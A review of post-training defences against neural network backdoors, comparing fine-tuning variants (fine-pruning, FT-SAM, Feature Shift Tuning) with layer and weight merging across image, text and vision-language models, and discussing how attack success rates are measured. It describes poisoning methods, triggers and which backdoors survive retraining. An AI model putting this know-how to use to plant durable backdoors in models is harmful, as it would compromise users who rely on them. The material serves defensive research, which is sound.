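# Merging layers or weights versus fine-tuning as defences against neural network backdoors

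## Backdoors, defences after training, and how success is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a neural network. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a sticker that makes the network label pictures of wolves, birds and dolphins as "dog". In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a change computed for one particular image, and it can fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor trigger works on almost any input, but only because the attacker altered the network beforehand.

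Most people who use a large network download it from a public repository or pay an outside firm to train it. Ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor because the test inputs lack the trigger. The recipient can still try to remove one by training the finished network a little further on clean data, merging adjacent layers inside it, or combining its weights with those of other networks. How these defences compare depends on what the attacker planted and what resources the recipient has. It also depends to a considerable degree on how each research group counts a successful attack.

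### Planting a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker takes a share of the training data (the poisoning rate), puts the trigger into each of those examples, changes their labels to the target class, and lets training run as normal. For a patch on an image, Wang and colleagues write the change as

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask. Where the mask is 1 the trigger replaces the picture, and where it is 0 the picture stays as it was.

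In *MergeGuard*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025) poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They added a patch to about 5,000 training photographs (10%), labelled them 0, and trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The trained network classified 90.44% of the clean test photographs correctly and put 94.03% of those with the patch into class 0. The attack doesn't require tampering with the training procedure, because the patch is a very reliable clue to label 0 and the network still learns to classify clean photographs from the other 90% of the data.

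Poisoning rates vary widely between experiments. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, mostly poison 20% of their text data. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, do the same for text but use 5% for images. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) uses 0.3% where the attacker relabels the poisoned sentences and 3% where the labels are unchanged. A low rate can be enough for an attack to succeed. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, Arora, He and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 81.2% of the time after 1% poisoning, compared with 97.9% after 20%.

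Five attacks on image classifiers recur in the literature on repair. BadNets, the attack in the example, stamps a visible patch on the image. Blended mixes a pattern into the whole image, and needed as few as 50 poisoned samples in its original paper. WaNet applies a slight, smooth warp that people find hard to see. SIG adds a signal to the images without changing their labels, so inspecting the training data reveals no wrong labels. In TrojanNN, the attacker takes a finished network, computes a pattern that strongly activates chosen internal neurons, and retrains the network on reconstructed data, so the original training set isn't needed. Li and colleagues also test BATT, whose trigger is a transformation of the image, and PhysicalBA, whose trigger is an object.

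For text, the simplest attack is again BadNets, which these papers call "BadNet". It inserts rare tokens such as "cf", "tq" or "mb" into a sentence at random. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The syntactic attack (also called Hidden Killer) paraphrases the input into an uncommon grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause. LWS (learnable word substitution) trains a model to swap words for synonyms, and the combination of swaps is the trigger. BITE uses many words at once and poisons the data until each is statistically correlated with the target label.

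These attacks differ in how much of the original sentence they preserve. Arora and colleagues show how each one changes the review "it's a scattershot affair, but when it hits its mark it's brilliant". The rare-word attack only adds "tq". The syntactic attack shortens the review to "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant". LWS replaces "it" with "sediment" and "hits" with "touches", and in the BITE version the film "misses its mark". The attacker's target label in this experiment is "negative", so BITE's change makes the label fit the sentence better, which matters for the measurements below.

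### What the recipient has, and three operations with similar names

In a post-training defence, the recipient has the network's weights and can change them, but does not know the original training data, the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Users cannot always discard a suspect network. Wang and colleagues point to those who have an uncommon task, or who have only the infected model and some validation data.

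All three defences need the model's weights, but they differ in what else they require. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues assume the defender has 5% of the clean dataset, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10's training set. Li and colleagues assume 20 to 50 clean samples per class and at least one other model from a related domain, which may itself have a backdoor. Arora and colleagues need no clean data for the repair itself, but they need other models with the same architecture and the same kind of output.

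The word "merging" covers two quite separate operations here, and one of them involves fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning continues training a single network on clean labelled examples, which changes its weights but not its arrangement of layers. Some versions add a penalty to the training objective or prune neurons beforehand.

Layer merging also works on a single network. A nonlinear activation function between two adjacent layers prevents them from being combined into one. The defender gradually makes this function linear while fine-tuning the network on clean data, then replaces the two layers with their product. Because layer merging includes fine-tuning, comparing the two defences means comparing fine-tuning with and without this change to the activation function.

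Weight merging combines several networks of identical architecture into one. Weight averaging (WAG) sets each weight to its mean across the networks. Module switching copies each weight matrix whole from one of the networks, and uses the clean examples only to choose among the possible combinations. Neither method trains the combined network further.

| Operation | Networks it starts from | Clean labelled data | Other models | What comes out |
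|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One | Yes | No | Same layers, new weights |
| Layer merging | One | Yes | No | Fewer layers, new weights |
| Weight averaging | Two or more | No | Yes | Same layers, mean weights |
| Module switching | Two or more | A few per class | Yes | Same layers, each matrix from one source |

The two defences have different requirements, which limits how far they can be compared. A hospital with one specialised network and a few thousand labelled scans can fine-tune, but may have no other model to average with its own. Someone who downloads a sentiment classifier from a public hub may find several closely related models there but have no labelled data.

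### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe the outcome of a repair. Write $f$ for the network, $D$ for the clean test set, $T$ for the operation that inserts the trigger, $y_t$ for the target class and $D_{nt}$ for the test inputs whose true class is not the target. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x\in D_{nt} : f(T(x))=y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}$$

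where ASR stands for attack success rate. A defender wants the ASR low and the clean accuracy unchanged, and each number is close to meaningless without the other. A network that assigns every input to one harmless class has an ASR of zero. Milder cases occur in practice: in the tests by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, a defence called Fine-Pruning brought the ASR of one vision transformer down to 5.31%, and its accuracy down to 31.56%.

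The ASR formula above is the one in *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), and *BITE* (2022) gives the same definition in words. Other papers define ASR differently. *DHBE* (2023), on a data-free defence, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) count only inputs that the network classified correctly without the trigger, so ordinary misclassifications are not counted as attack successes. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates a separate rate for each non-target class and averages them. This gives the same result on CIFAR-10, where the test classes are of equal size, but can give a different one on an unbalanced dataset.

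### Why the ASR does not fall to zero

A perfectly repaired network would behave like a benign model, which is the same kind of model trained on clean data. A benign model has no backdoor, but its ASR is still above zero because ASR counts every triggered input classified as the target class, whatever the reason. Arora and colleagues treat this figure as an approximate lower bound for any defence. They use BERT, a mid-sized language model, for their benign models, while Li and colleagues use the larger RoBERTa-large.

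| Benign model and dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | LWS | BITE | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 (2 classes) | 8.6 | 3.8 | 16.8 | 21.5 | 41.4 | 18.4 | Arora and colleagues |
| BERT, OLID (2 classes) | 33.3 | 39.3 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 30.7 | 42.4 | Arora and colleagues |
| BERT, QNLI (2 classes) | 11.3 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 35.2 | 15.4 | Arora and colleagues |
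| BERT, AG News (4 classes) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | Arora and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large, SST-2 (2 classes) | 4.1 | 2.2 | 16.5 | 12.8 | not tested | 8.9 | Li and colleagues |

All figures are ASR in per cent. Part of the spread comes from the number of classes and the models' ordinary error rates. With two classes, every non-target input that the model gets wrong falls into the target class. In OLID, tweets are classified as offensive or not offensive, and the target is "not offensive". Models are right only about 84% of the time on this dataset, so many offensive tweets count as successful attacks even without an attack. On AG News, which sorts news items by topic, accuracy is near 95% and the mistakes are spread over three wrong classes, so fewer of them count as successful attacks.

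The rest comes from how the trigger changes the text. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained BERT on clean SST-2 data and then tested it on triggered sentences. Rare words gave an ASR of 8.92%, and syntactic paraphrase gave 25.46%. An attack that rewrites sentences in the style of poetry reached 79.45% on the clean model and 93.35% on the backdoored one, so most of its apparent success did not come from a backdoor. They offer two reasons. Paraphrase can produce text unlike anything in training (21.1% of the poetry sentences, by their detector), and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. The review that now "misses its mark" seems to be an example of the second, and BITE does have the highest floor on SST-2.

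The floor also varies between studies of the same attack. For syntactic paraphrase on SST-2 with a BERT model, one group measured 16.8% and the other 25.46%. Averages also depend on which attacks are included. Without BITE, the BERT mean on SST-2 drops from 18.4% to 12.7%, and the lower figure is the one to compare with RoBERTa-large's 8.9%.

### A floor of ten per cent on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues list a benign vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 10.1% for BadNets, 10.2% for WaNet, 7.7% for BATT and 10.1% for PhysicalBA. A benign image model's ASR should be close to zero, since a small patch does not change what an image shows.

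Their stated protocol does not explain these numbers. They say the triggered test sets contain only samples from outside the target class ("automobile"), and their dataset statistics agree, with 9,000 triggered images out of 10,000. A model with 98.8% accuracy makes about 120 mistakes on the full test set. Even if all 120 were non-target images misclassified as automobiles, the ASR would be 1.3%. To reach 10%, the trigger would have to make a model never trained on it classify about 900 images as automobiles, and that number would have to be almost exactly the same for a patch, a warp and an object.

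Counting the target class gives a simpler account. If automobiles make up a share $\pi$ of the test set, and the model still recognises a share $r$ of them when the trigger is present, the measured figure becomes

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}_{nt} + \pi r$$

With $\pi = 0.1$, $r$ close to 1 and a true ASR near zero, the result is 10%. The lower value for BATT also fits if the transformation makes about a quarter of the automobiles hard to recognise. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and it fits the paper's other image dataset, TinyImageNet, only partly. With 200 classes, the same mistake would produce a floor of roughly 0.5%. The benign model's score of 0.51% for BadNets matches that floor, but its scores of 0.01% to 0.04% for the other three attacks look consistent with the stated protocol.

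In these CIFAR-10 figures, an ASR of 10% means that the backdoor is gone. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also use CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer, but some of their repaired networks have an ASR below 1% with accuracy above 97%, which would be impossible if images from the target class were counted. Their floor must therefore be near zero. Against WaNet, layer merging leaves an ASR of 1.62% in their test, and module switching with one benign partner leaves 10.3% in the other. The raw numbers differ sixfold, although both repairs removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

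### Excess over the benign model

The fairer figure is the difference

$$\text{excess} = \text{ASR}(f_{\text{repaired}}) - \text{ASR}(f_{\text{benign}})$$

with the same triggered inputs and the same counting rule for both networks. Shen and colleagues proposed the equivalent for attacks, the ASR difference (ASRD), which is the absolute gap between a backdoored and a clean model. For a defence it makes sense to keep the sign, because a repaired network can end up below the benign one.

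Subtracting the floor removes both ordinary errors and the effect of paraphrase. It also largely fixes the counting problem. If both networks recognise triggered automobiles equally well, the term $\pi r$ cancels, leaving the true excess times $1-\pi$. On CIFAR-10, a measured rate of 20% with a floor of 10% means that the backdoor still sends about 11% of non-target images to the target class.

The correction can change which attack looks hardest to defend against. After Arora and colleagues average six BERT models, BITE still succeeds 47.5% of the time on SST-2 and the rare-word attack 12.7%. These rates are 6.1 and 4.1 points above the benign model's, so the raw figures make the defence look much less effective against BITE than it is.

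Only an experimenter can compute the excess, since a defender who had a trustworthy benign model would use it instead. Not every group publishes the benign figure. The result tables of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues omit it, so their ASRs can't be corrected for the benign rate, which is probably small but which nobody has measured.

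## How fine-tuning removes a backdoor, and when it does not

In plain fine-tuning, the defender takes $n$ clean labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$, starts from the received weights $w$, and repeats the ordinary training update

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w),\qquad L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The formula does not include the trigger, so if fine-tuning removes the backdoor, it does so as a side effect.

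### The argument for plain fine-tuning

There are good reasons to expect that side effect. The defender's examples have correct labels and no trigger, so training on them doesn't strengthen the link between the trigger and the target class. Networks also tend to lose abilities that further training doesn't exercise, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues describe this forgetting as the assumption behind repairs by retraining. Ordinary accuracy should survive because the examples resemble the original training data and the network starts from weights that already classify them well.

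The step about forgetting is the doubtful one. Forgetting happens when a new task moves the weights away from the values learned on the old task. But clean examples already made up most of the attacker's training data. The network learned to classify them and to respond to the trigger at the same time, so the two abilities don't compete. Weights that have both score just as well on $L$ as weights that have only the first.

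### Why the weights may hardly move

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) gave an early version of this objection in *Fine-Pruning*. Many networks use neurons that output $a=\max(0,\,u\cdot x+b)$. If $u\cdot x+b$ is negative for every clean example, the output and its derivative are both zero on those examples, so the gradients for $u$ and $b$ are zero. The gradients for the weights leading out of the neuron are proportional to $a$, so they are also zero. If the backdoor sits in such dormant neurons, clean data cannot change it.

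Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on three backdoored networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The attack success rate fell from 77% to 43.5% for speech and from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs, roughly as the objection about dormant neurons predicts. For faces it fell from 100% to zero, even though that network also had neurons that activated only on images with the trigger, so dormancy evidently doesn't always protect a backdoor.

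Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, make a broader objection that needs no dormant neurons. A backdoored network already fits clean data well, so clean data produces small gradients everywhere. The mathematics of the loss shows why. If $s_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability it derives from the scores, then

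$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]$$

When the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, the difference between the predicted and target probabilities is near zero for every class. Every term in a weight's gradient has one of these differences as a factor, so fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly.

They offer this as a hypothesis and examine it on one network, a PreAct-ResNet18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack at 10% poisoning. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training set lowered the ASR only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weight norms of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer barely changed. In the first batch, the gradients were small for all 512 neurons and no larger for those that responded most to the trigger. So even with larger gradients, plain fine-tuning would not have targeted the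 backdoor.

The same group then compared defences on ten backdoors, again at 10% poisoning and with 5% of the clean data. The table includes fine-pruning and FT-SAM, two variants explained below. The count excludes images whose true class is the target, so its minimum should be close to zero.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
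| BadNets, each class sent to the next | 74.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| WaNet | 98.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| SIG | 97.9 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| CLA (labels unchanged) | 99.9 | 10.8 | 78.7 | 3.5 |
| TrojanNN | 100.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 | 4.1 |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 98.4 | 65.9 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| SSBA (trigger varies by image) | 97.1 | 90.0 | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Low-frequency trigger | 99.1 | 93.9 | 21.3 | 3.8 |
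| Mean ASR | 95.7 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 2.5 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 91.2 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

Plain fine-tuning removed some backdoors almost entirely and left others nearly intact. Small gradients may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. The networks with SIG and CLA backdoors started at about 84.5% clean accuracy and rose to over 90%, so they still had something to learn from clean data, and their gradients were presumably larger. But the BadNets and WaNet networks lost their backdoors even though they started at about 92% or 93%, like the networks that kept theirs.

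If the steps are small because the gradients are small, a defender can also raise the learning rate $\eta$. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) do this in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* with a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. The learning rate repeatedly rises from a base value to a high peak and falls back, with lower peaks after ten epochs. They report that the high rates make the network lose the backdoor and the low rates preserve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the schedule cut the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.7% to 8.2%, with 93.7% clean accuracy.

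That defender has a clean version of the whole training set, twenty times as much data as in the table above. Even so, Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning at the original learning rate did not always remove the backdoor. A shortage of clean data is therefore not the only reason fine-tuning fails, but it does make fine-tuning less effective. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, plain fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 33% with 10% of the clean training set, 39% with 5% and 48% with 1%. Individual results were noisier and did not always follow this trend. For TrojanNN, the ASR was 99.6% with 10% of the data, 35.5% with 5% and 99.7% with 1%. *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (2025) cites fine-tuning's dependence on clean data as the reason to correct the network's internal activations instead of changing its weights.

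### Fine-pruning

Liu and colleagues proposed deleting dormant neurons before fine-tuning. The defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls by a set amount, and fine-tunes the remaining network. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 2% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs, while lowering clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A low rate is harder to reach for traffic signs because that attack has no single target and any misclassification counts as a success.

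An attacker who expects pruning can prune the network first, train the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and put the deleted ones back as decoys. The defender's pruning then removes only the decoys. But the backdoor now shares its neurons with the clean task, so clean examples produce gradients there, and Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can therefore remove it. Fine-pruning reduced the success rates of the three backdoors to 0%, 0% and 36.6%. However, shared neurons don't guarantee removal, since fine-tuning without pruning left the speech backdoor at 52%, compared with 43.5% when the attacker had taken no precautions.

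According to Cheng and colleagues, deleting a neuron that serves both clean classification and the backdoor lowers clean accuracy. Retraining on clean data preserves the neuron's useful response but does not separate out its response to the trigger. Their defence caps each neuron's output at a level fitted to clean examples, because they observed that triggered images push the neurons behind a backdoor to unusually high values.

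Pruning may also help fine-tuning remove a backdoor even when it doesn't delete the neurons the backdoor depends on. Zhu and colleagues tested pruning alone against Blended, and it left the ASR at 99.3% while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.3%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 82.2%, but the two together reduced it to 8.3%. The backdoor worked as well as ever after pruning, so the deleted neurons can't have been essential to it. A plausible explanation is that pruning raised the loss on clean data, which made the gradients larger and allowed fine-tuning to change the other weights more. Adding pruning doesn't always help, though. Against CLA, fine-pruning left an ASR of 78.7%, compared with 10.8% for fine-tuning alone.

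*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights and avoids filters that are inactive on clean inputs. After fine-pruning had reduced accuracy by 5%, these attacks still had a success rate of at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, backdoors from ordinary poisoning had even higher success rates after the same treatment, at 93% to 98%.

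### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, changes how the training step is computed instead of deleting anything. It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. The objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a temporary change to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The matrix $T_w$ lets large weights change more than small ones. That choice rests on a correlation: in their backdoored networks, neurons with large weight norms tended to be the ones that responded most to the trigger.

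Every update has two steps. With $g=\nabla_w L(w)$ for the current batch, the defender first computes the change that raises the loss most,

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w\,g\|_2}$$

and then updates the original weights with the gradient at the shifted point:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w+\hat\epsilon)$$

The formula for $\hat\epsilon$ follows from approximating $L(w+\epsilon)$ by $L(w)+\epsilon\cdot g$. Writing $\epsilon=T_w u$ turns the limit into $\|u\|_2\le\rho$, and the best $u$ points along $T_w g$. Because the formula divides by the size of $T_w g$, $u$ has full length $\rho$ however small the gradient is. The network already fits clean data at $w$ but may not at $w+\hat\epsilon$, so the gradient there can be large even when the gradient at $w$ is small, which answers the small-gradient objection. Each step requires two gradient computations.

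On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the mean ASR to 2.5% with no loss of clean accuracy, and the group reported that the ASR stayed near 2% with only 500 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM cut the mean ASR from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%. Plain fine-tuning on the same dataset kept clean accuracy at 55.8% but left an ASR of 41.8%.

### When the attacker poisons very little

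All of those backdoors came from training sets with 10% poisoned data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested lower rates in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack) at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, and reserved 2% of the training data (1,000 images) for the defender.

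Their comparison divides the network into two parts. A feature extractor $\phi_\theta$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a linear classifier with weights $v$ turns the features into class scores. A defender can retrain either part or both:

- Linear probing keeps $\theta$ fixed and minimises the loss over $v$ alone.
- Plain fine-tuning minimises it over $\theta$ and $v$ together.
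- FT-init also trains both parts, but first replaces $v$ with random values.
- FE-tuning replaces $v$ with random values, freezes them, and trains only the feature extractor.

The table gives the ASR for each, along with FST, the group's final method, on the same networks.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
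| BadNets, 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 79.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Blended, 1% | 98.1 | 99.0 | 82.4 | 61.2 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.5 | 93.7 | 76.0 | 49.8 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.2 | 51.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent, 1% | 99.2 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 65.0 | 0.3 |
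| Label-consistent, 0.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| Mean ASR | 89.9 | 90.9 | 74.4 | 52.6 | 15.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 94.7 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 93.3 |

Linear probing did not help, and plain fine-tuning helped little. Strikingly, the BadNets backdoor was harder to remove with less poisoning, whereas plain fine-tuning had easily removed it at 10% poisoning in the earlier tests. FE-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points.

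Min and colleagues explain this by how the features of clean and triggered images lie relative to each other. They drew the features of two Blended networks with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. At 10% poisoning the triggered images formed a group apart from the clean images of the target class. At 1% the two groups were tangled together. This would account for the failure of linear probing. If a triggered image $T(x)$ has nearly the same features as some clean image $x_0$ of the target class, then

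$$\phi_\theta(T(x))\approx\phi_\theta(x_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\cdot\phi_\theta(T(x))\approx v\cdot\phi_\theta(x_0)$$

for any moderate $v$, and a classifier that recognises $x_0$ will put the triggered image into the target class too. Only a change to the features can separate them.

The contrast between FT-init and FE-tuning is better evidence for this account than the pictures. Both start from a random classifier, so both begin with a high loss and large gradients, but FT-init left a mean ASR of 52.6% and FE-tuning 15.1%. This suggests that small gradients are not the whole problem. FT-init lets the new classifier adapt to the old features, whereas FE-tuning freezes it, so the features have to change.

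The pictures can be read in more than one way. After fine-tuning a Blended network, Zhu and colleagues found that the triggered images still formed their own cluster, and took this as a sign that the backdoor had survived. Min and colleagues take a separate cluster as a sign that a backdoor is easy to remove. Both can be right, since a cluster may lie apart from the target class and still be on that class's side of the classifier's boundary. If so, the picture alone isn't enough to predict whether fine-tuning will work.

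The two groups also report different results at high poisoning rates. Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning and linear probing both defend against Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% or more, with linear probing bringing the ASR below 5%. Zhu and colleagues measured ASRs of 82.2% and 90.0% after plain fine-tuning at 10%, even though they gave the defender more clean data. Learning rates may account for some of the difference, because Min's group tried values up to three times as high. Plain fine-tuning is therefore less reliable at low poisoning rates, but it can also fail at high ones.

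The label-consistent attack was the hardest of the four to remove. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong, and makes their real content less useful for classification. The network then treats the trigger as one more feature of that class. FE-tuning reduced the other three attacks to an average success rate of 5.6%, but left this one at 35.7% with 5% poisoning, 65.0% with 1% and 22.2% with 0.5%. The success rate did not rise steadily as the poisoning rate fell, as it should if entanglement simply grew with less poisoning.

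### Feature Shift Tuning

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) is meant to move the features as FE-tuning does without the loss of accuracy. It trains the whole network from a random classifier, like FT-init, but penalises any return to the old one. With $v_0$ for the classifier weights of the received network, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v\cdot\phi_\theta(x),\,y)\big]+\alpha\,\langle v,v_0\rangle\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_2=\|v_0\|_2$$

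The term $\langle v,v_0\rangle$ is the inner product of the new and old weights. The constraint gives both the same length, so the term equals $\|v_0\|_2^2$ times the cosine of the angle between them, and the penalty depends only on the direction of $v$. Without the constraint, a defender could lower the objective indefinitely by pointing $v$ away from $v_0$ and making it longer, and the classification loss would no longer affect the result.

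For each batch, the defender computes the gradients of the classification loss, adds $\alpha v_0$ to the gradient for $v$, updates both parts of the network, and rescales $v$ to the length of $v_0$. The defender has no triggered images with which to locate the backdoor features, so Min and colleagues use the old classifier's weights, $v_0$, as a stand-in for the features the network had learned. Changing the direction of the classifier's weights forces the extractor to produce different features.

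FST was tested on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks at poisoning rates from 5% down to 0.3%, using ten epochs and $\alpha=0.2$. The average ASR over nineteen settings was 0.5% and the highest was 3.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. The label-consistent attack's ASR never exceeded 1.7%. Adaptive-Blend adds correctly labelled images with the trigger to make clean and triggered features overlap, and FST cut its ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%. With only 50 clean images, the overall ASR for the attacks tested stayed below 2%.

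Min and colleagues also compared FST with their own simplified version of FT-SAM, because the original code was not yet public. The simplified version left an average ASR of 22.1% over the nineteen settings, and 84.4% for the label-consistent attack at 0.5% poisoning. These results are some evidence about sharpness-aware training at low poisoning rates, but they are a weak test of FT-SAM as published. FST also has a weakness in networks that end with several linear layers. On VGG19, penalising only the last layer failed to remove the backdoors. When they extended the penalty to every layer of the classifier, the average ASR was 6.2%, with much more variation between attacks.

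### Transformers and multimodal models

Those experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and mostly concern small convolutional networks, but Min and colleagues also tested a larger model, a Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They adapted it to Tiny ImageNet with three backdoors at three poisoning rates, which gave an average ASR of 95.4% and a clean accuracy of 85.2%. Their simplified FT-SAM reduced ASR to 58.5%. FST reduced it to 0.2% but lowered accuracy to 79.7%. FT-init, which had done poorly on ResNet-18, reduced ASR to 1.9% and accuracy to 80.4%. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. On this transformer, then, most of the benefit came from discarding the old classifier, and FST's penalty added little. FST and FT-init both lowered accuracy by about five points, compared with one point on ResNet-18.

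Fine-tuning can also lower clean accuracy when it weakens a backdoor in a vision transformer. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes BI-BAU, a form of fine-tuning that creates a substitute for the trigger. It repeatedly alters clean images so that the backdoored network misclassifies them, then trains the network to give the altered images their true labels. When the defender doesn't know the target class, BI-BAU reduced the mean ASR on a vision transformer from 85.4% to 5.4% over ten attacks. Mean clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.1%, and for the Blended attack it fell from 95.3% to 73.0%. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also found that Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy on one of their vision transformers.

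The 2026 study also shows that backdoors from attacks that keep correct labels remain hard to remove. On ResNet-18, I-BAU, an earlier method that also fine-tunes on altered images, left ASRs of 93.6% for SIG and 99.7% for Narcissus, a newer attack of this kind. The study again attributes this to entangled clean and trigger features, but here the ASRs were near 100% before the repair, so the problem is not limited to low poisoning rates. BI-BAU reduced the ASRs to 0.5% and 2.2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about nine to ten points on those two attacks. A low ASR immediately after such a repair can also be misleading, because brief retraining on a few poisoned examples restores many of these backdoors.

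*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning did badly on LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, two models that take images and text and respond in text. On LLaVA, fine-tuning on clean data left the attack success rate (ASR) above 83% for five of six attacks in a test on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. On Qwen3-VL, it lowered the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The paper's proposed replacement, OrthoPurify, still starts with a little fine-tuning, using eight steps on 64 clean examples to produce an approximately benign model. It then removes the directions in the weights that it attributes to the backdoor, without retraining the model broadly.

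Fine-tuning on more clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies a backdoored text retriever, a model that finds documents for a search system. Its retrieval score was 54.0 on clean queries and 25.6 on triggered ones. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs left a wide gap between the two scores, with or without first pruning 30% of the weights. Training for longer did not consistently help.

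How the attacker builds the backdoor can matter more than the amount of retraining. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that ordinary words trigger in an image-search model. Fine-tuning for five epochs on the clean training set cut the backdoor's ASR from 100% to about 10%. When the attacker had also added small adversarial changes to the training images, the ASR stayed above 60% after the same fine-tuning.

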